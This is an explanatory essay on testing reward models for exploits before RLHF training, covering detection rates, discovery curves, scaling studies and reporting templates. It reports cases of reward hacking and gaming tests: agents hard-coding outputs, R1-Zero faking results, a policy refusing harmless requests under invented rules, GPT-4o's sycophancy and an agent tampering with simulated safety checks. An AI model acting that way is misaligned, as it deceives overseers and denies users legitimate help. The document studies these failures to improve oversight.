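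A team can look for gaps in its search in the same way, by mixing known exploits into the responses the judge reads. If the generator proposes an exploit in 90% of campaigns and the judge recognizes half of those, the detection rate is 45%. In that case, improving the judge will help far more than generating more responses.

Planted exploits lose their value as a test once the team has used them to improve the search. Anthropic developed and tested its auditing agents on the same puzzle, and it acknowledges this problem, though it took steps to limit the effect. The team should hold back some planted exploits until it has finished changing the search.

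### Discovery curves

A team can also use the record of the search to plot a discovery curve, which shows how many different kinds of response the search has found as it examines more responses. While the curve is still rising, further searching is likely to find more kinds, but once it flattens, the search has probably found most of what it can reach.

The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, puts a number on this. If $f_1$ kinds have appeared exactly once among $n$ responses, the probability that the next response is of a new kind is about

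$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

The kinds that appeared only once are informative because the search nearly missed them. If 40 kinds have each appeared once in 2,000 responses, the next response has about a 2% chance of being a new kind.

Ecologists use this idea to estimate how many species they have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to find security flaws. If a search has found no exploits, counting kinds of exploit gives an estimate of zero. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that the estimate still gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes an error. This works if the tester counts every kind of behavior, including the harmless ones, because an undiscovered error would be a new kind of behavior.

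For a reward model, the team would sort the high-scoring responses into kinds, such as long lists, flattery and legal memos. In the example with 2,000 responses, the chance that the next one is an exploit would then be at most about 2%. But the sorting has to separate exploits from good responses. If memos with invented precedents are grouped with memos with real precedents, the first memo with an invented precedent won't count as a new kind.

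The estimate can also easily be too low in a particular sample, although Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) prove in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* that it is too high on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects, the estimate after 25 reports averaged 29.3%, compared with a true figure of 27.7%, but it was below the true figure in 47% of samples.

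A team that checks the estimate after every response and stops as soon as it looks low enough will also tend to stop when the estimate is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure that holds with 95% confidence however often the team looks and whenever it stops. In tests that sampled from 4,961 sessions of AI coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 kinds, the limit held throughout in 97.3% of trials. Bringing it below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. With a cheap AI judge and spot checks, it took only 896 checked labels but 8,943 sessions.

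The guarantee requires independent draws from the tasks the system will face after release, or from a distribution that differs from them in a known way. A search that learns from its own results doesn't meet this condition. Böhme tested the ordinary Good–Turing estimate on a fuzzer that builds on its earlier successes. The fuzzer ran on six programs for a total of 8.2 months, and despite this adaptation, the estimate became more accurate as the runs went on.

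But the estimate predicts only what the same fuzzer will find next. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas make this point when they contrast fuzzing with reports from users. A flat curve shows that a search has little left to find by its own methods, but training may find exploits by other methods. For example, the gradient search on the Qwen model could have had a flat curve without reaching the empty answer that training found. The curve also has to start again after a patch, because removing one exploit can lead the optimizer to another that it would not otherwise have tried.

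### Whether planted exploits are too easy to find

The calculation for 17 out of 20 assumes that the search finds natural exploits as often as planted ones, but it may well find them less often. People plant the flaws they can think of, and searchers are likely to think of the same ones. Planting can also leave traces. *AuditBench* warns that training a model on one narrow habit changes a small, interpretable part of its internals, which may make the habit easier to find than one that arose gradually. The tool that had models continue passages of text succeeded in over 80% of runs on models trained on documents, but brought much smaller gains on models trained on conversations. It may have done so well on the first group partly because continuing text resembles the way the researchers had planted the habits.

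If the team's search finds natural exploits only half as often as planted ones, its detection rate for natural exploits is 42.5% instead of 85%. A reader who was initially 90% confident that an exploit exists would then be 84% confident after one clean campaign, instead of 57%, and 63% confident after three, instead of 3%.

Planted exploits could also be harder to find than natural ones, which would bias the test in the opposite direction. The models in *AuditBench* and in the replication of the Marks experiment were trained to conceal their flaws, unlike ordinary reward models. Some natural exploits are also cruder than anything a careful person would plant, such as the high scores that Nemotron 340B gave to text without punctuation.

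One remedy is to use natural exploits as controls. The team can take reward models with exploits that earlier attacks or training runs exposed, and give the models to searchers who don't know about the exploits. The gradient search would have failed this test on the Qwen model. Exploits that somebody has already found are probably easier to find than those that nobody has, so this remedy reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

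The team can also plant exploits in several ways and use the lowest detection rate it measures. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recommend testing audit tools on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which best resembles the models auditors will face. If the lowest rate were the 22.2% from their hardest group, a search that found nothing would lower the reader's probability that an exploit exists only from 90% to 88%.

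Poor performance on planted exploits is informative even if they are easier to find than natural ones. In that case, a search that misses most planted exploits will miss an even larger share of natural ones, so finding none is very weak evidence that none exist. A high detection rate is harder to interpret, because it may be only an upper limit on the rate for natural exploits.

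## Whether stronger optimizers find subtler exploits

Controls measure how well a search finds exploits that people planted or already knew about. But the policy a team is about to train may be stronger than anything the team searched with, and a common argument predicts that it will find exploits that are also harder to notice:

1. Every learned reward model scores some bad outputs too highly.
2. A stronger optimizer reaches more outputs, including more of the overrated ones.
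3. Developers patch the exploits that their searches find and their judges recognize.
4. The exploits that remain are therefore those that only a stronger optimizer reaches and only a better judge notices.

If this is right, a clean result from a weak search is least informative about the systems that people worry about most.

### What patching leaves behind

Learned reward models clearly make errors. *HARVE* tested eight open models with between 0.6 and 20 billion parameters, and they preferred the good response to its hacked counterpart in 68% to 84% of pairs. Every model was weak in at least one category. When the hacked response had its hedges removed, one 3-billion-parameter model preferred the good response only 21% of the time. Greater size did not prevent these errors, since the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than some much smaller ones in most categories.

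Patching removes exploits, but not all of them. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting preferences on the latest policy's responses, retraining the reward model and training the policy again. Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round, most of all when they kept the data from every earlier round. For most methods the gains tapered off after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth with every method. The models were small, with 410 million parameters in the policy and at most 160 million in the reward model. A gold reward model labeled all the data, and its labels were correct by definition, so the remaining errors did not come from faulty judgments. A human judge would probably leave more errors.

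Patching also changes the mix of exploits. Suppose a reward model has 80 obvious exploits and 20 subtle ones, and a search and its judge together catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. If the patches create no new exploits, 8 obvious and 18 subtle ones remain. The subtle share has risen from 20% to 69%, so the next exploit someone finds will probably be subtle, even though the reward model now has fewer exploits of both kinds.

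The exploits in this example are subtle mainly because developers filtered out the obvious ones. Optimization alone selects for high scores, not for subtlety, and some of the strongest optimization in earlier experiments produced crude exploits, such as the policy that stopped doing mathematics and wrote one empty sentence. Subtle exploits dominate only when something removes the obvious ones, such as a patch, a KL penalty that keeps the text fluent, or a reviewer who stops the run after seeing gibberish.

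### More steps, a more capable policy, more actions

"Stronger" can mean three things, and the evidence differs for each. The simplest is more training steps with everything else unchanged. In overoptimization curves, true quality can rise at first and fall later, so a short search can miss exploits that a longer run would find.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to compare two short stories and write a verdict, then trained policies on those verdicts. A larger gold model rated the policies on an Elo scale, like the one used in chess. A 4-billion-parameter policy learning from a trained judge of the same size, which reasoned before answering, rose to a rating of 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy that learned from an off-the-shelf version of the judge was at 542 at that step. Training the judge made it better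 at its task and produced a better policy early on, but a slightly worse one by the end.

A more capable policy can write things that a weaker one can't, however long the weaker one trains. With judges that reasoned, Raychev and colleagues found that their largest policy, with 8 billion parameters, reached the highest peak but started to decline at around step 130, compared with step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy. Gao and colleagues' policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence regardless of size. Both findings could hold if a larger policy reaches the same divergence in fewer steps. In that case, a divergence limit from a small pilot might also work for a larger policy, but a step limit would let it train for too long. The gold model in the newer experiments is only a learned judge, which agreed with 79% of the Reddit votes behind its training data, and a limited check with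 another judge was inconclusive.

Two other training studies reported opposite trends with model size. In the environment used by *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters exploited the evaluator at a rate of 8%, while base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families did so at rates of 45% to 50%. The small model had also failed to learn what the evaluator would accept. This knowledge doesn't fully determine behavior, though, since an instruction-tuned Llama model scored highest on knowledge of the evaluator but exploited it less than the other instruction-tuned models did. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studied models that handle both images and text, found that larger models hacked less, but even its best combination of model size, reward and data left a hacking rate of 11.9%.

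One explanation for the disagreement is that a more capable policy is better at both the real task and finding exploits. Making a model larger increases hacking if the smaller model couldn't find the exploit, but may reduce hacking if the smaller model exploited the reward because it couldn't do the task.

The third kind of strength is a larger space of actions. A chatbot can only write text, but an agent with tools may be able to edit a test, a log or the program that grades it. Wang and colleagues describe an escalation as policies become more capable, from exploiting surface features such as length, through fabricating reasoning and manipulating the judge, to tampering with the environment. These stages classify reported cases, and nobody has shown that systems pass through them in that order. The importance of access is more certain, since a policy that can't edit files can't tamper with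 its test files, however capable it is.

### Sudden shifts in simulated agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied several kinds of optimizer strength separately. They built nine flawed reward functions for four simulations: road traffic, a COVID-19 epidemic, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the flawed rewards, varying the number of parameters by two to four orders of magnitude, and measured the true rewards.

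True reward fell as agents grew in five of the nine cases, and in four of these the behavior changed abruptly at some size. In one traffic simulation, the researchers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway drove faster, but anyone stuck on the ramp had a very long commute.

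The researchers also tried the other kinds of strength, each in one environment:

| What they increased | Environment | Effect on the flawed reward | Effect on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | Riverraid | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| Precision of actions | Traffic | Roughly unchanged | Fell |
| Accuracy of observations | COVID-19 | No clear change | Fell slightly |

The two lower rows are awkward for a team that watches only the reward, because the score gave no sign that anything had changed.

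Stronger optimizers did not always do worse on the true reward. Pan and colleagues rewarded Riverraid agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and treated the game's score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better and also scored more points. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.

These experiments are good evidence that a trend across weaker agents can break without warning. They are weaker evidence about reward models, because people wrote the reward functions by hand and gave most of them an obvious gap. They also don't support the claim that stronger optimizers find subtler exploits, since anyone watching the simulation would notice a car parked on a ramp.

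### How much information a safe reward would need

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) states the most general form of the worry as a theorem. A designer's true reward $r^*$ assigns a value between −1 and 1 to every possible outcome. The designer gives an agent a proxy $\hat r$, fixed in advance. The agent knows how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards are consequentialist, which means they depend only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about.

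Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. A robot controlled by an untrained network has no information about the world or its designer's wishes, so it falls over and lies there. The best average true reward that such an uninformed policy can earn is $V_0$. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward function has detailed information about the world but an arbitrary goal, and may rearrange everything in reach. The best average true reward from optimizing an uninformed reward function is $\bar V$, with standard deviation $\bar\sigma$. Marklund and colleagues expect $\bar V$ to be far below $V_0$. A catastrophe is performance below some threshold $V^\dagger$ between $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ and $V_0$, so it is always worse than the best uninformed policy.

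The theorem gives the minimum information that a proxy must contain about the true reward to keep the agent above the threshold:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\right).$$

$\mathrm{Bern}(v)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $v$. A capable agent that tries to bring about an outcome has some chance of succeeding, averaged over the environments it might face. The attainability $p_{\text{att}}$ is this average for the outcome where it is highest.

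A simplified case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose all the outcomes are divided at random into a billion piles, and the designer has to write the proxy without knowing which one pile the environment will make available. The agent will take the highest-scoring outcome in that pile, so the proxy needs to give a safe outcome the top score in a typical pile. If 1% of outcomes are safe and the designer wants the top one to be safe half the time, the divergence is 2.3 bits per pile, or 2.3 billion bits in all. A preference comparison provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 billion comparisons if they were the only source of information.

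Marklund and colleagues think realistic cases are far worse. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and edits the simulator so the tests still pass. The designer could patch this failure after noticing it, but could not list every possible failure in advance because there are too many. Describing one outcome might take terabytes of data, and a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

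### The assumptions behind the theorem

The most important assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning one forged citation is bad reveals nothing about the next. Real reward models do generalize, though imperfectly. Marklund and colleagues address this by applying the same formula to groups of outcomes, where all members of a group have the same reward. They argue that grouping helps little because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all. That is plausible for groups of nearly identical outcomes, but not for broad groups. If an agent could bring about some member of a group such as "the grid ran safely" in half of all environments, the requirement in the example would drop from 2.3 billion bits to fewer than five.

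Reward models also get information from sources other than preference comparisons. Most start as language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about what people want, and information from any source counts in the theorem. A 7-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter has room for 112 billion bits. That capacity makes billions of bits of the right information possible, but doesn't guarantee that the model contains them.

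The theorem also assumes that the designer's preferences are unrelated to what the environment makes attainable. This can be only roughly true, because human preferences developed in the world that agents will act in. It also requires an agent that maximizes exactly and knows its environment fully, which no current training run produces.

The definition of catastrophe is also hard to apply to a chatbot whose reward model scores one response at a time. An untrained network writes gibberish, and a perfect optimizer of a random reward would too, so the gap between $V_0$ and $\bar V$ may not exist. The theorem is a much better fit for agents that act on the world, especially if a reward model scores the results of a long task.

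A second result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. Even if the designer can convey only a little information, some proxy within that limit does better than $V_0$ when optimization is weak enough. The agent in this result maximizes expected proxy reward minus its KL divergence from a set of starting policies, as many RLHF runs do. The only substantial condition is that some of the equally good starting policies sometimes turn out better than others. However, the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy exists. It doesn't show that a reward model fitted to preference labels is one, or how much optimization is too much.

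Both results concern a reward that the designer fixes in advance. One possible remedy, which Marklund and colleagues suggest, is to update the reward as the agent acts, but they leave open when this would avert catastrophe.

### Evidence from coding agents

Most recent measurements come from coding, where tests serve as the reward. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features and used them to improve their programs over many steps. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. The paper defines the reward hacking gap as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden tests.

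All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models, ranked by a general knowledge test, had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores. This is evidence against the claim that capability makes exploitation worse, though part of the trend reflects competence. In the most common failure, an agent wrote each database command as a separate piece of code that worked alone but not in combination with the others. One such program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. This is an exploit in the sense that the program's visible score overstated its quality, but the agent may have been unable to write a better one. Weaker models produced more of these failures, which a reviewer would find hard to notice.

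More search had a different effect from more capability. The gap did not disappear as the agents took more steps, and the largest gaps often grew. In one run, an agent produced a genuine C compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search method later selected another program from the same run, a 2,900-line lookup table of expected outputs for the visible tests. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Longer tasks were also riskier. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

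Two much-cited numbers seem to support the opposite side. Zhao and colleagues summarize other work as finding that reinforcement learning increased exploit rates from 0.6% to 13.9%. The figures come from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that they could solve honestly or by shortcuts, such as reading a file of answers meant for the grader. DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%).

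The difference is real, but its cause is less certain than the summary implies. DeepSeek developed both models from the same base model, V3 mainly through supervised fine-tuning and R1-Zero through reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero therefore also lacks any restraint that V3 learned from fine-tuning. For this reason, Thaman calls the comparison observational and claims only an association.

The wider results show how poorly capability alone predicts exploitation:

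| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

The two models that solved the most tasks are near opposite ends of the range for exploits, so training must matter a great deal.

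As the last column shows, all 13 models exploited shortcuts more often on the harder tasks, which offered the same shortcuts but took more work to solve honestly. Someone who tested the two Claude models only on the standard tasks would have found no exploits, though with that sample size, finding none was compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%. Neither Claude model's increase is statistically significant on its own, but the pattern across all 13 models is.

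Other benchmarks also suggest that capability increases hacking mainly when an honest solution is impossible or much harder than the shortcut, and that developers can train models to take fewer shortcuts. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most of the five models tested hacked more as the tasks became harder. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) set tasks that no honest program could pass, and more capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time on one set of tasks, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend in hacking over time, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models.

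None of these rates carries over directly to a learned reward model. A coding agent can often inspect its grader. In one of Thaman's examples, R1-Zero read the script that would check its submission, found that the script never opened the trained model it asked for, and submitted an empty file in the model's place, along with invented accuracy figures. A reward model has no such script, so a policy has to learn its weaknesses from the scores. The coding benchmarks also mostly test finished models, while a team with a reward model wants to know what training will do. But the effect of difficulty could well carry over. A policy that can't find real precedents for a legal memo has more to gain from inventing them than one that can.

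### Training as a weaker adversary

Even a strong policy may miss exploits that a deliberate attacker would find, because its training isn't designed to break the reward model, as the contrast with Bukharin and colleagues' attacker showed. Training may never find an exploit that is extremely rare under the current policy, while ordinary improvements are available from the first step.

Developers can also keep updating the reward model during the run, using feedback on the policy's latest responses. The reward model then has to be accurate only about what the policy writes now and what it might write before the next update. It can remain vulnerable to a determined attacker without harming the policy. But this method requires a lot of feedback if correcting one exploit does little to prevent the next.

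The distinction between training and attack is less sharp for capable policies. A weak policy finds an exploit by accident, and training then reinforces it. A policy that reasons before it answers can work out what its evaluator is likely to reward and try that on purpose, so it may propose exploits early on that random variation would very rarely produce. Thaman found that 72% of exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit rationale, usually one that presented the shortcut as a sensible way to save time. Someone reading the reasoning would catch many of these attempts, but the other 28% came with no rationale.

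### Searching with a weaker system

Policies that train longer, are more capable or have more actions available can reach exploits that a weaker search cannot. Whether they use them depends on how hard the honest task is for them and how developers trained them. It is much less certain that these exploits are subtler. Neither SpecBench nor Thaman's benchmark tested whether people find stronger models' exploits harder to notice, and the failures in SpecBench suggest that weak models produce many inconspicuous ones.

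If a team searches for exploits with a weaker system than the one it will train, a clean result is evidence about the weaker system. The hack rates in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* suggest how misleading that result could be. A team that ran a pilot with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and read 20 independent responses would have had a 19% chance of seeing no hacking. The larger models exploited the same evaluator in nearly half of cases.

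Repeating the weak search will keep missing exploits that only the larger policy can reach. The team could instead run the search with policies of several sizes, up to the size it will train. If exploits become more common with size, a clean result from the smallest policy deserves little weight. If they become rarer, that is somewhat reassuring, but the abrupt changes in Pan and colleagues' simulations are a reason not to extend the trend beyond the largest policy tested. If the trained policy will have a larger action space, there may be no trend to extend. A search limited to writing text can't find exploits that require editing a file, so its clean result doesn't cover a policy that will have tools.

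## Reporting a clean result and checking it during training

A report that a team found no exploits is hard to judge unless it explains how the team searched and what the team wants to conclude. Developers rarely publish enough detail. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about leading AI models and found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials. None of the nine explained how closely related the trials were.

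### What to report

Kaur proposes a template with 22 entries for reporting tests that find no harmful outputs. The entries include the procedure, the unit of trial, the number of trials, the upper limit on the failure rate, the detection and false-alarm rates, and the claim that the result supports. Most of the entries also apply to a search for exploits, but readers also need to know the search budget, the judge and the training conditions. The training conditions include the version of the reward model, its weight among any other reward signals, the starting policy, the prompts, the tools available and the planned amount of optimization.

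If people or AI agents carried out the search, the team should also publish the instructions the searchers received. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that the type of risk named in the instructions affected the results about as much as the choice of model. Searchers told to look for flattery may never ask for a legal memo, so their clean result is weak evidence that the reward model doesn't reward invented precedents.

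The team should define an exploit, choose the judge and set the stopping rule before the search starts. Otherwise it can turn a worrying result into a clean one by deciding afterward that a borderline response doesn't count.

Here is the template for the team with 10,000 clean responses, assuming that it drew its 500 prompts at random from the training set:

| Entry | The team's search |
|---|---|
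| Claim | Exploits are rare among the reference policy's responses |
| Definition of an exploit | Scores above the average for its prompt, and the judge finds it clearly bad |
| Procedure | Random sampling, with no optimization |
| Search budget | 10,000 responses, scored and judged |
| Unit of trial | One response, in groups of 20 per prompt |
| Exploits found | 0 in 10,000 responses |
| Correlation within a prompt | Unknown; assumed to be 0.48, as in the tests of Gemma |
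| Upper limit if responses are independent | 0.03% |
| Upper limit with the assumed correlation | 0.16% |
| Likelihood ratio, 1 in 1,000 against 1 in 2,000 | 0.39 with the assumed correlation |
| Share of known exploits that the judge recognizes | Not measured |
| Detection rate on planted flaws | Not measured |
| False-alarm rate | Not measured |
| Training conditions covered | None; the sample covers only the reference policy |

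There are two upper limits because Kaur recommends calculating one from the actual counts and one from a model of the clustering. Clustering also affects the likelihood ratio. If the responses were independent, the ratio would be 0.007, which would almost rule out the higher exploit rate. At 0.39, a reader who had thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 28% chance.

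The team could fairly summarize its result like this:

> A judge found no exploits in 10,000 responses that the reference policy wrote to 500 random training prompts. If the judge recognizes exploits, and responses to the same prompt are no more alike than we assumed, exploits make up less than 0.16% of this policy's responses to such prompts, with 95% confidence. We have not tested whether training against the reward model would produce exploits.

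The sample is strong evidence against an exploit rate of 1%, which would almost certainly have shown up, but it isn't enough to call the reward model robust.

### How much evidence the decision requires

The evidence a team needs before it starts training depends on how much harm a missed exploit would do. At Kaur's threshold for the likelihood ratio, $1/(L\,O_0)$, going ahead and waiting have the same expected loss. $O_0$ is again the prior odds, and $L$ is the loss ratio, the loss from going ahead with an exploitable reward model divided by the loss from needlessly delaying a sound one.

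Suppose the team now runs the search that found 17 of 20 planted exploits. Each independent campaign that finds nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.15, if misses are due to chance and there are no false alarms. The team starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the model is exploitable. A needless delay would set it back a week, and an exploit that reached users would do as much damage as a 20-week delay, so $L$ is 20 and the threshold is 1/180, or 0.0056. Two clean campaigns give a ratio of 0.0225, so the team needs a third, which lowers the ratio to 0.0034. If the team allows for the uncertainty in a detection rate measured on only 20 controls, it needs a fourth.

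Checks during training reduce the evidence required, because an exploit caught early costs less. If the team would lose only three days of training by catching an exploit and going back, the numbers change as follows:

| Exploits caught during the run | Loss ratio | Largest acceptable likelihood ratio | Clean campaigns needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.0056 | 3 |
| 90% | 2.4 | 0.047 | 2 |
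| All | 0.43 | 0.26 | 1 |

Good checks can therefore replace part of the search. They replace less of it if both use the same judge, because the judge will probably miss the exploits it missed in the search.

### A limit on KL divergence

The team's upper limit of 0.16% applies to the reference policy, and the bound derived earlier limits how common exploits can become as the policy moves away from it. Exploits can't exceed 5% of responses while the KL divergence stays below about 0.12 nats, or half of responses while it stays below about 2.5 nats. Many training runs go much further than that, so in practice a KL limit is more useful as a signal to stop and search for exploits again than as a guarantee.

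A KL penalty is weaker than a limit on KL divergence, since the policy can still move far from the reference model if the reward is high enough. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that adding a penalty did not prevent reward hacking in their experiments. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that some developers have dropped the penalty from large training runs aimed at reasoning. The paper calls the penalty a last-resort hedge because it limits the damage from a flawed reward without repairing the reward. A team that trains without a penalty can still measure the divergence and stop at a limit it set in advance.

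The reward can keep rising after true quality has started to fall, so the team needs evidence other than the reward to decide when to stop training, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out.

### A held-out judge

One such source is a judge that plays no part in training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini grading each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, they had GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The two scores rose together until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

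Yang and colleagues used the stronger judge only at intervals because it cost 20 times as much. They looked for the two judges' scores moving in opposite directions and ignored the size of the gap. A stricter judge would give lower scores throughout, but strictness alone wouldn't make its scores fall while the other judge's rose. They acknowledge that a judge whose errors change as the policy changes could still produce a false alarm.

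The opposite mistake is more dangerous, and Liu and colleagues found a case of it. They used a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model as the held-out judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. When the smaller judges scored without reasoning first, their scores rose while the held-out judge's fell, which exposed the reward hacking. But when the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, the held-out judge's scores rose too, slowly at first and then quickly from somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000.

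When the researchers read the responses of the policy that scored best, they found that it had learned to refuse harmless requests. Asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, it replied that the platform's rules forbade writing essays, made up the text of those rules, and added a note praising its own refusal. All of the more than 100 responses they read followed this pattern. Rewriting the judge's instructions to target the trick didn't help. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no role in the training. On creative writing, it preferred the policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

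Part of the problem was that the held-out judge was not independent, because it had supplied both the labels and the written reasoning that the smaller judges learned from. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges on the labels alone, the resulting policies no longer scored well with the held-out judge, which exposed the hacking again. A team should therefore choose a held-out judge that had no part in building the reward model. Even this may not be enough, as the GPT-4.1 result shows, so someone should also read a sample of responses at each check, particularly after a sudden jump in the score.

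### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 had good test results despite a problem with its reward. The update added a reward based on users' ratings, which can favor agreeable answers, and made other changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

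The offline evaluations and the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model, both looked good. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but it had not asked its expert testers to look for it, and some of them were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the encouraging results than to a few testers' unease, which it later called the wrong decision.

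The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The model flattered users and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

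The A/B tests were a weak check. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such tests, and the update had trained the model partly on the same kind of ratings. A model trained to earn approval tends to do well on a test that counts approval, whether or not its answers are better, and the same problem applies to reward models.

The case also shows why a report should state the weight of each reward signal. A search of one reward model doesn't cover a run that combines it with others, because changing the mixture can remove a restraint that another signal provided. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over problems with a model's behavior, even when the evidence is only qualitative.

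### Searching again at checkpoints

During training, developers regularly save copies of the policy, called checkpoints. The team can sample from the latest checkpoint to replace a limit that has become too loose. Suppose the team reads 3,000 responses to different prompts and finds no exploits. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 0.1% for that checkpoint. Exploits can make up at most about 3.7% of the policy's responses until it has moved 0.1 nats from the checkpoint, however far it has moved from the original reference policy.

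Repeated checks need larger samples, because each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident in all the limits from 20 checks, the team needs 99.75% confidence in each. That changes the rule of three into a rule of six, so each check needs 6,000 responses to establish the same limit.

The team can also restart its optimizing search from a checkpoint, which may let the search reach exploits that were too far from the original policy. If the search takes as much compute as Bukharin and colleagues' attack, which used 192 GPU-hours, the team might run it at a few checkpoints and rely on samples at the others.

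Before release, the team can test the finished policy on prompts from real users. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the new model write another. OpenAI tested it on about 1.3 million conversations. Its estimates of how often unwanted behavior would occur after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst was off by about a factor of 10. The method would also have caught GPT-5.1 using its browser as a calculator while presenting this to users as a search. But OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so it can't replace a search for rare exploits.

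### Goblins and other suspect features

The team may notice a change in the policy's writing that isn't clearly bad, such as frequent use of a particular word. It can check whether the reward model is responsible by comparing the scores of responses to the same prompt with and without that feature. OpenAI used this method to trace why its models mentioned goblins so often, but only after it had released several of those models.

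The first clear signs came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began looking into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked OpenAI to include them. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI did not find this especially alarming.

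After GPT-5.4 launched, OpenAI and its users noticed a bigger increase in mentions of goblins. This time OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. Responses with this personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other ChatGPT responses.

The instructions explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training had made it worse. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. It favored the responses with those words in 76.2% of the audited datasets, while a reward with no preference would do so in roughly half.

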